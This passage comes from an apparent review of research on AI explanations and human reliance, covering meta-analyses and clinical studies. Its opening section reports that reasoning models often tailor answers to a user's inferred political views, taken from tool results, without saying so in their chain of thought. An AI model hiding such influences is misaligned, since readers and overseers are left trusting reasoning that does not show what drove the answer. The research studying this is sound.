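In the usual hint test, the hint is in the user's message. Many current models also use software tools to fetch emails, notes and web pages, which can influence their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 newer open-weight models reported such influences. In one scenario, a county board was voting on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model had information suggesting that the user was liberal or conservative. This was either a plain summary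 or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's result.

The researchers asked more of the chain of thought than a mention. It had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They then calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording this:

$$\text{silent adoption} = F \times (1 - R)$$

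$F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference, and $R$ is the share of those answers where the reasoning records the decision. If $F$ is 50% and $R$ is 40%, silent adoption is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for information from tools. A second language model, used as a judge, gave higher values of $R$ for every model but confirmed the main pattern. An answer may match the user's preference without being caused by it. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the information.

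Asking for a better explanation did not reliably fix the problem. Instructing the models to name their sources and state how each had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption of information in the user's message rose.

In the loan example, the bank's language model might find an old email in which the officer doubts that restaurant owners repay their loans. It could then recommend refusing a restaurant owner's application and explain this with a sensible paragraph about her debts. The officer would take this as independent support for his opinion.

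Readers would have even less to examine if future models solved more hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### How fluent explanations affect readers

A reader can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, and may judge it by how well it reads. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 people in the United States, who saw a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models answered 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly.

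The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

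In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, typically between 64 and 115 words, made people more confident in the answers than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) than with the bare statement (0.57). The models in this study are old, and newer ones make fewer errors on such questions, but people have not necessarily become better at noticing the errors that remain.

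Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a three-by-three grid. They could change their choice after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

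These figures combine two kinds of explanation, prose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and heat maps from an image model, so they don't isolate the effect of prose. Also, no group took a second look without an explanation, and a second look alone might have raised confidence too.

In the next two experiments, groups of 20 students each received a different kind of help from the AI. One experiment used the puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten problems in each. An error counted as corrected only if the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

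| Task and what students saw | Right AI answers followed | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and model's prose | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law test: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law test: answer and model's prose | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law test: answer and expert's prose | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
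| Law test: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues concluded that prose made people substantially worse at correcting errors in the puzzles, and that showing probabilities worked significantly better. In the latest version, they report that the differences in error correction between the kinds of help were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and that no addition to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy. The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% is large enough to justify a bigger experiment, but with 20 students per group and four AI errors each, it could be due to chance.

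On the law questions, the model's prose helped students follow more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%, a result that few of the earlier experiments found. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one of the two may be a mistake, but the difference in accuracy is large. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on similar questions, by contrast, explanations helped when the AI was right and harmed when it was wrong. One plausible reason the two tasks gave different results is that a reader can check an argument against the text of a question more easily than a description against a pattern of shapes.

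People may misjudge how well they did even when a language model improves their work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems with a language model. The participants scored about three points higher with the model's help, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

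### What readers prefer and what helps them

Designers can present the same reasoning in different ways, for instance as a plan followed by its steps or as a series of smaller questions. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 participants. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers planted one error in some of the texts. Participants had to find the faulty step or say there was none. The table shows the three most popular formats.

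| Format | Preferred overall | Found the planted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The most popular format was much worse than plain steps for finding errors. It led in popularity by only two votes, and the false alarms involved only a few people per format, but the difference in finding errors is large enough to be harder to dismiss. Participants also rated plain steps highest for reliance and ease of understanding, so their opinions were not wholly misleading. The study used only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, so it shows how well people check reasoning, not whether they reject wrong answers.

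Experienced users can also respond to the wrong features of an explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied quiz tournaments in which 23 skilled players worked in teams with AI systems. On joint questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and made a final choice. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

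One question was to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence. The players had already chosen nitrogen and kept that answer. Someone who followed the more confident AI would have been wrong.

Gor and colleagues then examined 57 features of the explanations. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were among the best predictors of a correct answer. The players' choices were more closely associated with quotations and with wording that resembled the question. Only the use of specific evidence was among the top six predictors of both correct answers and players' choices. These are correlations from a quiz, so they can't show that adding evidence to an explanation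 would improve people's choices. But they suggest that a system could win trust by repeating the user's words.

### Sources, stated doubt and contradictions

One reply to these findings is that designers should give readers something to check instead of more prose. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people who assessed factual claims. An AI judged each of eight claims true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, then either accepted the verdict or chose to do more research. One group also saw a prose explanation of the verdict, another saw a prose explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

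The written explanations did not significantly change how much people relied on the AI. People without them accepted 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. That gap of 37 percentage points was the same for people given explanations of the verdict, and was 39 points for those given explanations of uncertainty. People in all groups said they used the documents more often than the AI's verdict or its certainty. However, 83% of those without written explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with them. Readers may have treated the explanations as a summary, which saves time but is risky if the summary is inaccurate.

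Checking was unusually easy in the experiment because the documents were one click away on the same screen. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people followed links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, they withheld the names of the sources, and some participants judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics. Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

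Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence that sources help. Adding them to a language model's answers reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, as case-by-case calibration requires. The researchers caution that poor sources or broken links would presumably not help. If most readers never open a link, a list of respectable-looking references could also reassure them about an answer the references don't support.

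Stated uncertainty has a more mixed record. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses in which a model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" accompanied the answers it was less confident in. People who saw these responses were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. They often lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted, much like the participants in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment.

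Showing a model's uncertainty helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In Cohen's legal questions, the model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, which may be why showing the probabilities didn't help. In the quiz tournaments, teams were right only 52.3% of the time when they based their decisions on confidence scores.

Inconsistencies within an explanation can also alert readers that an answer may be unreliable, as Kim and colleagues found. One of Warren's participants reported that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". This is a reason to keep some prose, since a bare answer has no logic to check. But a wrong answer with a coherent explanation lacks this cue, and Lim's participants often missed a planted error even when they were looking for one.

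Sources are therefore the best supported of the three remedies, but they help readers check the answer, not how the model reached it.

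## What the studies show when pooled

Experiments on AI explanations often have conflicting results, even when the tasks are similar, as in the two experiments with law school admission questions. A meta-analysis combines many such experiments to estimate the average effect and how much it varies across them.

### Average effects and the variation around them

Experiments measure performance on different scales, so researchers first convert each result into a standardised mean difference:

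$$d = \frac{\text{average score with explanations} - \text{average score without}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would mean five more correct decisions in 100. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The meta-analyses of performance below use Hedges' g, which expresses effects in standard deviations and corrects for small samples.

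The researchers then average the effects, giving more weight to precise results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) included a small experiment in which people chose insulin doses with AI advice. Those who also saw example cases were right 73% of the time, against 65% for those who saw only the advice, an effect of 1.36. In a much larger experiment on dog breeds, people who saw the AI's certainty as well as its answer were right 80.1% of the time, against 79.9% for the others, an effect of 0.02. The second result counted nearly four times as much towards the average.

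An average can hide large differences. One article in the same sample tested a single type of rule-based explanation on two tasks. With the explanations, accuracy rose from 70% to 73% when people judged incomes, but fell from 63.9% to 60% when they predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Heterogeneity is variation in the true effect from study to study. A common measure of it, I², is the percentage of the variation in results that sampling error doesn't explain. Another is the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall.

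### Explainability and trust

The most literal version of the explainability-trust hypothesis predicts that people will trust a system more if they find it more explainable. In 2025, researchers pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between the two, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but explainability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

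This relationship is weak. Among the half of users who find a system most explainable, about 56% will also be in the more trusting half, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. If explainability and trust were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

The researchers describe even their main result inconsistently, calling it moderate in the abstract and weak in the text. "Weak" is more accurate, since 96% of the variation in trust has other sources. They concluded that explainability contributes to trust but isn't the only or the main factor.

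Most of these studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the correlation between explainability and trust can't show whether people followed the AI's advice, or whether they followed it when it was right. Explanations that made wrong advice more convincing would also strengthen the correlation. When researchers ask people how explainable a system seems, it is also uncertain which causes which, because someone who already trusts a system may judge its explanations more generously. The pooled result therefore gives slight support to the claim that explanations raise trust, but no support to the claim that they help people match their trust to the system's reliability.

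### What explanations add to AI advice

The effect of explanations on people's decisions, as distinct from their trust, depends on the comparison group. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies, from 27 articles, that measured how accurately people sorted cases into categories. People given AI advice with explanations did considerably better than people with no help. But explanations added very little for people who already had the AI's answer, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

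| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **Explained AI advice against AI advice alone** | **0.09** | **0.01 to 0.16** |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
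| Example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

(All rows below the one in bold also compare explained advice with AI advice alone.)

If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an officer who received AI advice with explanations would make about five more correct decisions in 100 than he would alone. The explanations would account for about one of those five.

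Even that average may be too high. Haag rated each study with a standard tool for judging the risk of bias in randomised trials. Some researchers hadn't described how they assigned people to groups, and others had excluded participants after assignment. Explanations seemed to help more in the less rigorous studies. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies at low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those at high risk. The high-risk figure is uncertain because it comes from only four studies, but without them the overall average drops to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

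The low-risk label was also fairly lenient, because Haag didn't mark studies down if their only fault was the lack of a published analysis plan. However, Haag found no sign that researchers or journals had held back unfavourable results.

Feature attributions had a small but significant benefit and counterfactual explanations did not, but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. The counterfactual category also included explanations that state which changes would leave the output the same. Participants in these experiments were judging cases, as the loan officer does, so the experiments didn't test the main purpose of counterfactual explanations, which is to help someone like the refused applicant contest a decision or get a better one next time.

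Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. A list of influential inputs may be enough for a quick classification, while a hypothetical alternative may be more useful to someone trying to learn how a system behaves. This would explain why results vary within each type of explanation, but the meta-analysis didn't measure how well explanations suited their tasks.

The earlier analysis by Schemmer and colleagues produced a similar estimate. Across 11 comparisons, explanations added 0.07 to the effect of AI advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The prediction interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so a new study could plausibly find that explanations do moderate harm or bring a substantial benefit. The two estimates are not independent, because the analyses share some articles. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, whereas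 in some studies in Haag's analysis both groups received it as part of the advice.

Schemmer also found that, compared with no help, explained AI advice had an average effect of 0.72 when people judged texts but only 0.01 when they judged tabular data, which loan officers usually work from. The tabular figure comes from just two articles, mostly about defendants, so it may reflect those particular tasks. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about applying results from hotel or beer reviews to decisions about credit or bail.

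Both meta-analyses measured accuracy, which can improve while case-by-case calibration gets worse, as it did for the hypothetical loan officer. Some of the small average gain could come from people like him, who just agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Haag couldn't check whether the effect depended on the AI's accuracy, because too few studies had usable data on such factors.

### People and AI against the better of the two

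A bank might also want to know whether an officer and an AI together do better than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 effects from 106 experiments to find out. They call the result "human augmentation" if the combination outperforms the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" if it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The loan officer would have made 62 correct decisions alone, and the AI would have made 80. With explained advice he made 75, which is augmentation but not synergy.

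His result is typical. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to this second comparison, which averaged −0.25 in the 142 effects with explanations and −0.21 in the 228 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and study the factors that did matter.

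The results depended partly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination usually beat both, with an average effect of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People working alone judged about 55% of the reviews correctly, and the AI's help raised this to 69%, still below the AI's own accuracy. People identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help.

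Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. If so, explanations may often fail because recognising a bad reason takes much the same knowledge as doing the task. The experiments they pooled date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the less favourable case, in which the AI outperforms the person, has probably become more common.

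Vaccaro's finding about explanations is weaker evidence than Haag's because it largely compares different experiments. The experiments with explanations may have used harder tasks or more accurate AI systems than those without. Haag compared groups within the same study, where usually only the explanation differed. Differences between experiments made up about 74% of the total variation in Vaccaro's analysis, and differences between effects within the same experiment about 24%, leaving only about 2% for sampling error (I² = 97.7%). Variation that large could easily hide a small benefit from explanations.

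### Learning from outcomes

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed how the experiments in the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis were designed. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, without any practice and without finding out which answers were correct. Only ten papers included outcome feedback, where participants are told the correct answer after they decide.

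Feedback could help people learn to use explanations to judge a model's recommendations. Suppose the bank's model tends to be wrong when its explanation puts most of the weight on a recent change of address. An officer who sees how the loans turn out could notice this pattern and start to question such recommendations. Without the outcomes, he couldn't tell which explanations tend to accompany wrong recommendations.

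The reanalysis fits this account. When people had explanations but no feedback, the average effect on synergy was −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This suggests that feedback and explanations may work best together.

The figure of −0.31 compares people who had AI advice with explanations to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It doesn't show that explanations harmed people's performance, because it includes no comparison with people who had the same advice without explanations.

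The positive figure comes from only 24 effects in four papers, and its interval includes zero. More importantly, no study randomly assigned some people to receive feedback and others not, so the papers with feedback may have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues, whose experiment was among the four, deliberately chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. A person and an AI working together can more easily outperform the better of the two when they are about equally accurate than when the AI is far ahead, whether or not the person receives feedback.

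Berger and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the analysis with each of Vaccaro's factors added one at a time, including whether people or the AI performed better alone. The direction of the results stayed the same each time. But this can't rule out that several factors together produced the pattern, and the factor for who performed better doesn't measure the size of the difference. Berger and colleagues also count 172 effects with explanations, while Vaccaro counted 142, although both analyses supposedly use the same coding.

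Data on individual decisions would be more informative, because they show whether people improve as they gain experience. Berger and colleagues examined three such data sets and found that people gradually learned to side with an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had useful signals. They acknowledge that only experiments that vary the opportunity to learn can establish cause.

If feedback makes explanations useful, loan officers are poorly placed to benefit from them, because they find out late whether a loan is repaid and never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A bank could let them practise on old loans with known outcomes, but those records also leave out refused applicants. Officers could learn to recognise some of the bad loans that the model approves, but much less about the good borrowers it rejects.

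### Whether participants could have known better

Even a perfectly rational person might have done badly in many of these experiments. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision in principle. Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score each combination, and they need enough information to estimate how likely each outcome is. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one experimental condition.

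In an example close to one of theirs, participants decide whether to book flights, with advice from an AI that predicts delays and is right 80% of the time. They lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that is late or reject one that is on time. Nobody tells them how common delays are.

Suppose the AI is 80% accurate for both late and punctual flights, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the prediction has an 80% chance of being right, so the best choice is not to book. But if only 10 flights in 100 are late, the AI will correctly flag 8 of them and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 punctual ones. The flight then has only about a 31% chance of being late (8 in 26), and the participant should book it despite the warning. Someone who knows only that the AI is 80% accurate can't tell which situation applies.

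In the version that Hullman and colleagues describe, participants who see explanations follow more wrong advice, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance. But the participants have no way to work out when following the advice is the better choice, so they have to guess, and different people may guess differently.

This standard also changes what counts as a mistake. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person has nothing else to go on, the best policy is to follow it every time, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Researchers who judge each decision by its outcome will record the wrong ones as overreliance. Fok and Weld's distinction between strategy and outcome leads to the same objection to this method.

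When participants have enough information, researchers can look for the step where participants went wrong. A loan officer might misjudge how often borrowers default, misread the explanation, understand it but give it too much weight, or estimate the risk sensibly and then make the wrong choice. An explanation can help with some of these problems and not others, so a total score is a poor guide to improving it.

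Feedback can supply some of the missing information, because people gradually learn how often the AI is right and in what kinds of cases. But Hullman and colleagues point out that people learn very little from a single case, so experiments that rely on feedback alone need many trials. The 30 decisions in a typical study may be too few, even when participants learn the correct answer after each one.

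This criticism doesn't invalidate the small average benefit that Haag found. If researchers assign people to groups at random, a difference in accuracy still shows the effect of the explanations in that experiment, whatever the participants knew. The criticism is a stronger objection to the common conclusion that explanations fail because people are careless or biased. Explanations might help more if people also knew how common each outcome was and how well the AI had done on similar cases. An experienced loan officer probably knows roughly how many borrowers default and what a bad loan costs the bank, which is an advantage over a study participant paid a few dollars to judge flights.

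## Evidence from clinicians, decision subjects and the public

Most study participants so far have been members of the public with nothing at stake. Doctors and nurses have more of the knowledge needed to notice a bad explanation, and decision subjects, such as people who receive a court ruling or a grade, care whether the decision is right. Researchers have studied clinicians, mostly with medical images, far more than decision subjects.

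### Clinicians' own reports of trust

For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust in AI. Five reported higher trust and three found no effect. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on factors such as their complexity and coherence.

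The count is less informative than it looks because the studies varied so much. One had two participants, and one of the five favourable studies didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part. The largest, by Liu and colleagues, surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. As with the pooled correlation between explainability and trust, the influence could run in either direction. In another study, by Evans and colleagues, 70% of the pathology specialists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people can misjudge what changed their minds. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies.

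Two of the ten studies, both by Naiseh and colleagues, looked at how physicians and pharmacists used explanations when prescribing cancer treatment. Some skipped them because they were not interested, didn't want the delay or thought the explanation contained nothing new. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm what they had already decided. Busy clinicians can ignore explanations, whereas laboratory participants may read every one because researchers show it to them.

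### Heat maps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is using the wrong information. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

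After two cases without AI, each clinician saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

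| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

(Changes are from a baseline of 73.0% without AI.)

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, which was the clue clinicians needed. The dermatologist in Ferrario and Loi's hypothetical case overruled the AI after a similar warning, but many real clinicians evidently didn't.

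Heat maps reduced the damage from the biased model by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps might therefore have done slight harm or undone more than half of the damage. A hospital would be unwise to depend on heat maps to counter bias, although the study doesn't prove that they are useless for this.

Part of the problem may be that the clinicians didn't know what to look for. Nearly 67% were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Someone unaware of this may find highlighted bones odd but not conclude that the prediction is unsound. Training might help, but this experiment didn't test it.

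### Marks on a brain scan

Annotations were more useful in an experiment on bleeding inside the skull. For *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) recruited 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each reviewed the same 50 patients' head scans in three sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's verdict and once with the verdict and annotations on the scan. Annotated advice made participants less likely to reject correct verdicts, and it improved their diagnoses and confidence, particularly in difficult cases where the patient had a bleed.

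*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the figures from the study, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, so a clinician who was right 75% of the time without AI would be right about 85% of the time with such advice. But the comparison is with no AI, so the gain includes the benefit of the AI's verdict as well as any benefit of the annotations. It also covers only cases in which the AI was right, so part of it could be due to persuasion.

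Still, these annotations might help more than Jabbour's heat maps. A mark on a scan points to a particular spot, where a trained clinician can look and decide whether there is blood. This is similar to the highlighted path through the maze, and it fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. A heat map over the bones instead requires the clinician to work out what the model has learned and why that is a mistake.

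Gaube and colleagues also found that rejecting good advice harmed performance more than accepting bad advice. The AI was right in 80% of cases, so participants had four times as many chances to make the first mistake as the second. Clinicians in other fields also seem to reject good advice often. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports simulations where more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis and then saw the AI's opinion. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. These participants relied on the AI too little, so even an explanation that was merely persuasive might have helped them. The same explanation would be dangerous with a biased model like Jabbour's.

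### How much explanations add for specialists

In other studies of specialists, most of the benefit came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

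Results for skin cancer varied between studies. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cancerous and harmless lesions) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with AI support. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

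The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find that explanations improved accuracy. Seventy-six dermatologists averaged 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain was small, and a department that introduced the explanations should expect some of its doctors to get worse.

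Explanations may be most useful to people who know enough to check them but would struggle to do the task alone. In an experiment by Gaube and others, included in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review, physicians in internal and emergency medicine diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately when the AI's advice came with annotations. Radiologists showed no significant benefit, and neither group became more confident. The original paper, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), notes that the radiologists were already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement. The experiment analysed only six cases per person and had fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed a small effect.

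### The same aids for doctors and lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave doctors and lay people the same types of explanation. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Three of the four groups each saw one type of explanation as well, either a heat map, similar images with the same label, or text written by a language model.

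| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

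Every kind of explanation amplified the effect of the AI's answer, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fluent prose amplified it most. Written explanations had the best overall results only because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a weaker AI, written explanations would do more harm than good if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

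Lay people also had trouble judging the quality of the written explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor still helped people more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. When the AI was wrong, GPT-4V, the language model that wrote the explanations, often described a harmless mole in terms used for melanoma, for example by saying that its two halves did not match. GPT-4V is now old, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. But a model that writes better might be even more persuasive when it has to justify a wrong prediction.

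In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnosis from photographs of skin diseases. Without AI advice, they were right 11.5% of the time, and the advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most and the written explanation least, although the difference between them was not significant. Wrong advice hardly changed accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise.

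That conclusion needs caution, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, whereas lay people choosing between two answers started at about 70%. Because the tasks were not comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of students than physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. But a student who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the diseases it got wrong would also count as deferential, which makes the difference between physicians and students hard to interpret.

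Xu told MIT, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The experiments support the claim about beginners more strongly than the claim about experts. Written explanations didn't make physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did, but physicians who read them were more confident in the diagnoses they got right than in those they got wrong. Physicians without AI showed almost no such difference.

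### Are clinical explanations a false hope?

Before most of these results appeared, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for decisions about individual patients, explanation methods were unlikely to create trust among health workers, make AI decisions transparent or reduce bias. They recommended rigorously testing models on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

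Jabbour's experiment supports them on bias, since heat maps didn't reliably protect patients from a model that responded to age. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) also supports their doubts about transparency, as it still describes post-hoc methods as unstable and only partly faithful to the model. They seem to have been too pessimistic about trust, because it rose in half of the studies in Rosenbacke's review and in the first melanoma study. But increased trust is a poor reason to require explanations if diagnoses don't become more accurate.

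The brain-scan study is the best counterexample to Ghassemi and colleagues' conclusion, and it suggests a narrower version of it. Clinicians can use an annotation that marks a visible sign of disease to check a diagnosis without understanding how the model works. Whether the annotation also describes the model's reasoning matters much less. Ghassemi and colleagues were criticising methods that try to reveal that reasoning, so a useful annotation doesn't refute them.

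*To explain or not to explain?* reports the argument that health professionals care more about whether information comes from a well-tested source than about how it was produced. But a model that overdiagnoses pneumonia in very old patients could still score well on average in testing, and developers would discover the fault only if they examined its results by age. Even a well-tested system does little good if doctors ignore it, so hospitals might sometimes get better results from a slightly less accurate one that doctors understand.

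### Telling people how reliable the AI is

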